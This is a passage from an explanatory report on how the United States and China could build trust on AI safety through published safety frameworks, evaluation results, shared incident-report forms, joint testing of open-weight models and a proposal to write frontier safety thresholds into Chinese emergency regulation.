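Safety frameworks are the easiest place to start. At the Seoul summit in 2024, three Chinese companies (MiniMax, 01.AI and Z.ai) signed commitments that included publishing one. Zhang and colleagues report that eight of the 20 companies that signed had broken this promise, including all three Chinese companies. At least some of the other five were from outside China. The Chinese companies could build on a framework that the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published in July 2025. It sets "yellow lines", which require extra precautions, and "red lines", which can stop a model's development or release.

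Outsiders would learn more from test results. Concordia AI found that only three of 13 Chinese developers had published results from their risk evaluations. DeepSeek has reportedly tested its models for hacking ability and self-replication, but it hasn't published the results. Chinese practice here lags behind official statements about frontier risks. But CAICT, a state research institute, has published some results. In November 2025 it reported on 15 code-writing models from Z.ai, DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen family and rated two of them high risk. A company could publish similar scores while withholding the test questions and any techniques it used to bring out a model's full ability.

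American companies could start by disclosing facts that they guard more closely than Chinese companies do, such as the size of their models and the computing power used to train them. Competitors would learn something about costs and methods. But if the US government wants to limit large training runs, it can't easily ask for Chinese figures while American companies hide theirs.

The countries could begin with a shared form for incident reports. TC260's emergency guide divides incidents into ten categories and four levels of severity, and American officials could match each of their own reporting rules to one of those levels. Deadlines vary widely. New York's new law will require developers to report safety incidents within 72 hours, while the European Union's code of practice allows two days for serious damage to critical infrastructure and five for serious cybersecurity breaches. The code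 also says that reporting an incident isn't an admission of wrongdoing, a principle that would be valuable in a form shared by rivals.

In early 2026 OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, spread quickly through Chinese companies and local governments. China's national cybersecurity response centre publicly warned that the agent might misunderstand instructions and delete emails or important production data, and regulators restricted its use in state-owned companies and government offices. Foreigners could learn from the warnings which failures worried Chinese officials. Officials would find it harder to publish the same details about a failure at Alibaba or DeepSeek.

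Foreign evaluators don't need permission to test models with open weights, so the first joint exercise could use one of these. American and Chinese institutes could each test the same model with their own secret questions and compare the results. They would need enough questions to tell a real disagreement from chance. If both sets are equally hard, the model answers a share *p* correctly and each institute asks *n* questions, then chance alone will usually produce a difference of up to about

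1.96 × √[2p(1 − p) / n].

With *p* = 0.6, this comes to 14 percentage points for 100 questions and four points for 1,000. A ten-point difference would therefore mean little with 100 questions but a good deal with 1,000.

Closed models would be harder to test, because the evaluators would need access that a spy could misuse. Even American companies find it difficult to test each other's models. Anthropic and OpenAI did so in 2025, but *The US and China Begin a Dialogue on AI* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes a plan for companies to stress-test each other's public models in 2026 as only nearly agreed. A Chinese company would have more reason to fear an American evaluator than Anthropic has to fear OpenAI. A laboratory in a country that both governments trust, perhaps Singapore, could run the tests and report only the scores.

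### Adding safety thresholds to China's emergency system

A binding domestic rule would reveal more than a company's promise, because it would apply to every covered developer and a government couldn't quietly drop it. Zhang and colleagues propose one that uses procedures China already has. Their paper is an example of low-risk cooperation, since its authors work at Chinese, British and American universities and rely on public documents.

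They want Chinese regulators to require companies to have a "frontier safety policy", their term for a safety framework that sets thresholds in advance. A company would choose its thresholds, and its response to each, before it has a profitable model waiting for release.

Chinese emergency law divides the response to a disaster into four phases. For a model that might help people break into computer networks, they could work like this:

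| Phase | What the company would do |
|---|---|
| Prevention and preparedness | Set a threshold for hacking ability and choose safeguards |
| Monitoring and early warning | Test the model regularly and watch for suspicious requests |
| Response and rescue | Restrict access and report the incident |
| Recovery and reconstruction | Find out what failed and rehearse a better response |

Frontier safety policies would mainly serve the first two phases. Zhang and colleagues are concerned with catastrophes, which they expect to cause at least dozens of casualties or billions of dollars in damage.

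The change would fit into the registration process for public AI services. A company would add a frontier safety policy, with several thresholds above the model's current abilities, to the records it already keeps. It would also add tests for catastrophic risks to the existing security assessment of 31 risks, and could use tests the Shanghai AI Laboratory has already developed. The company would pay for the extra testing and might have to delay a release, while regulators would need staff who could tell a serious policy from a copied one.

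The proposal has some precedent in a February 2024 draft of the Chinese standard, under which developers were to pay attention to long-term risks, including AI that copies itself or helps make biological weapons. The current standard's list of risks omits these, so the proposal would restore an idea that officials have already considered. Zhang and colleagues also see Anthropic's retreat from its promise to pause development as a reason to put such promises into law.

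The proposal has gaps. If companies set their own thresholds, they could set them too high to have any effect. The tests would cover only anticipated dangers, as Zhang and colleagues admit. Companies would still not have to register models they use only in-house.

Foreigners might not learn much either, because the policies and results would go to Chinese regulators. Beijing could partly fix this by requiring companies to publish a version without trade secrets. California has required large AI developers to publish their safety frameworks since January 2026, so Chinese companies would have to disclose little more than their largest American competitors already do.
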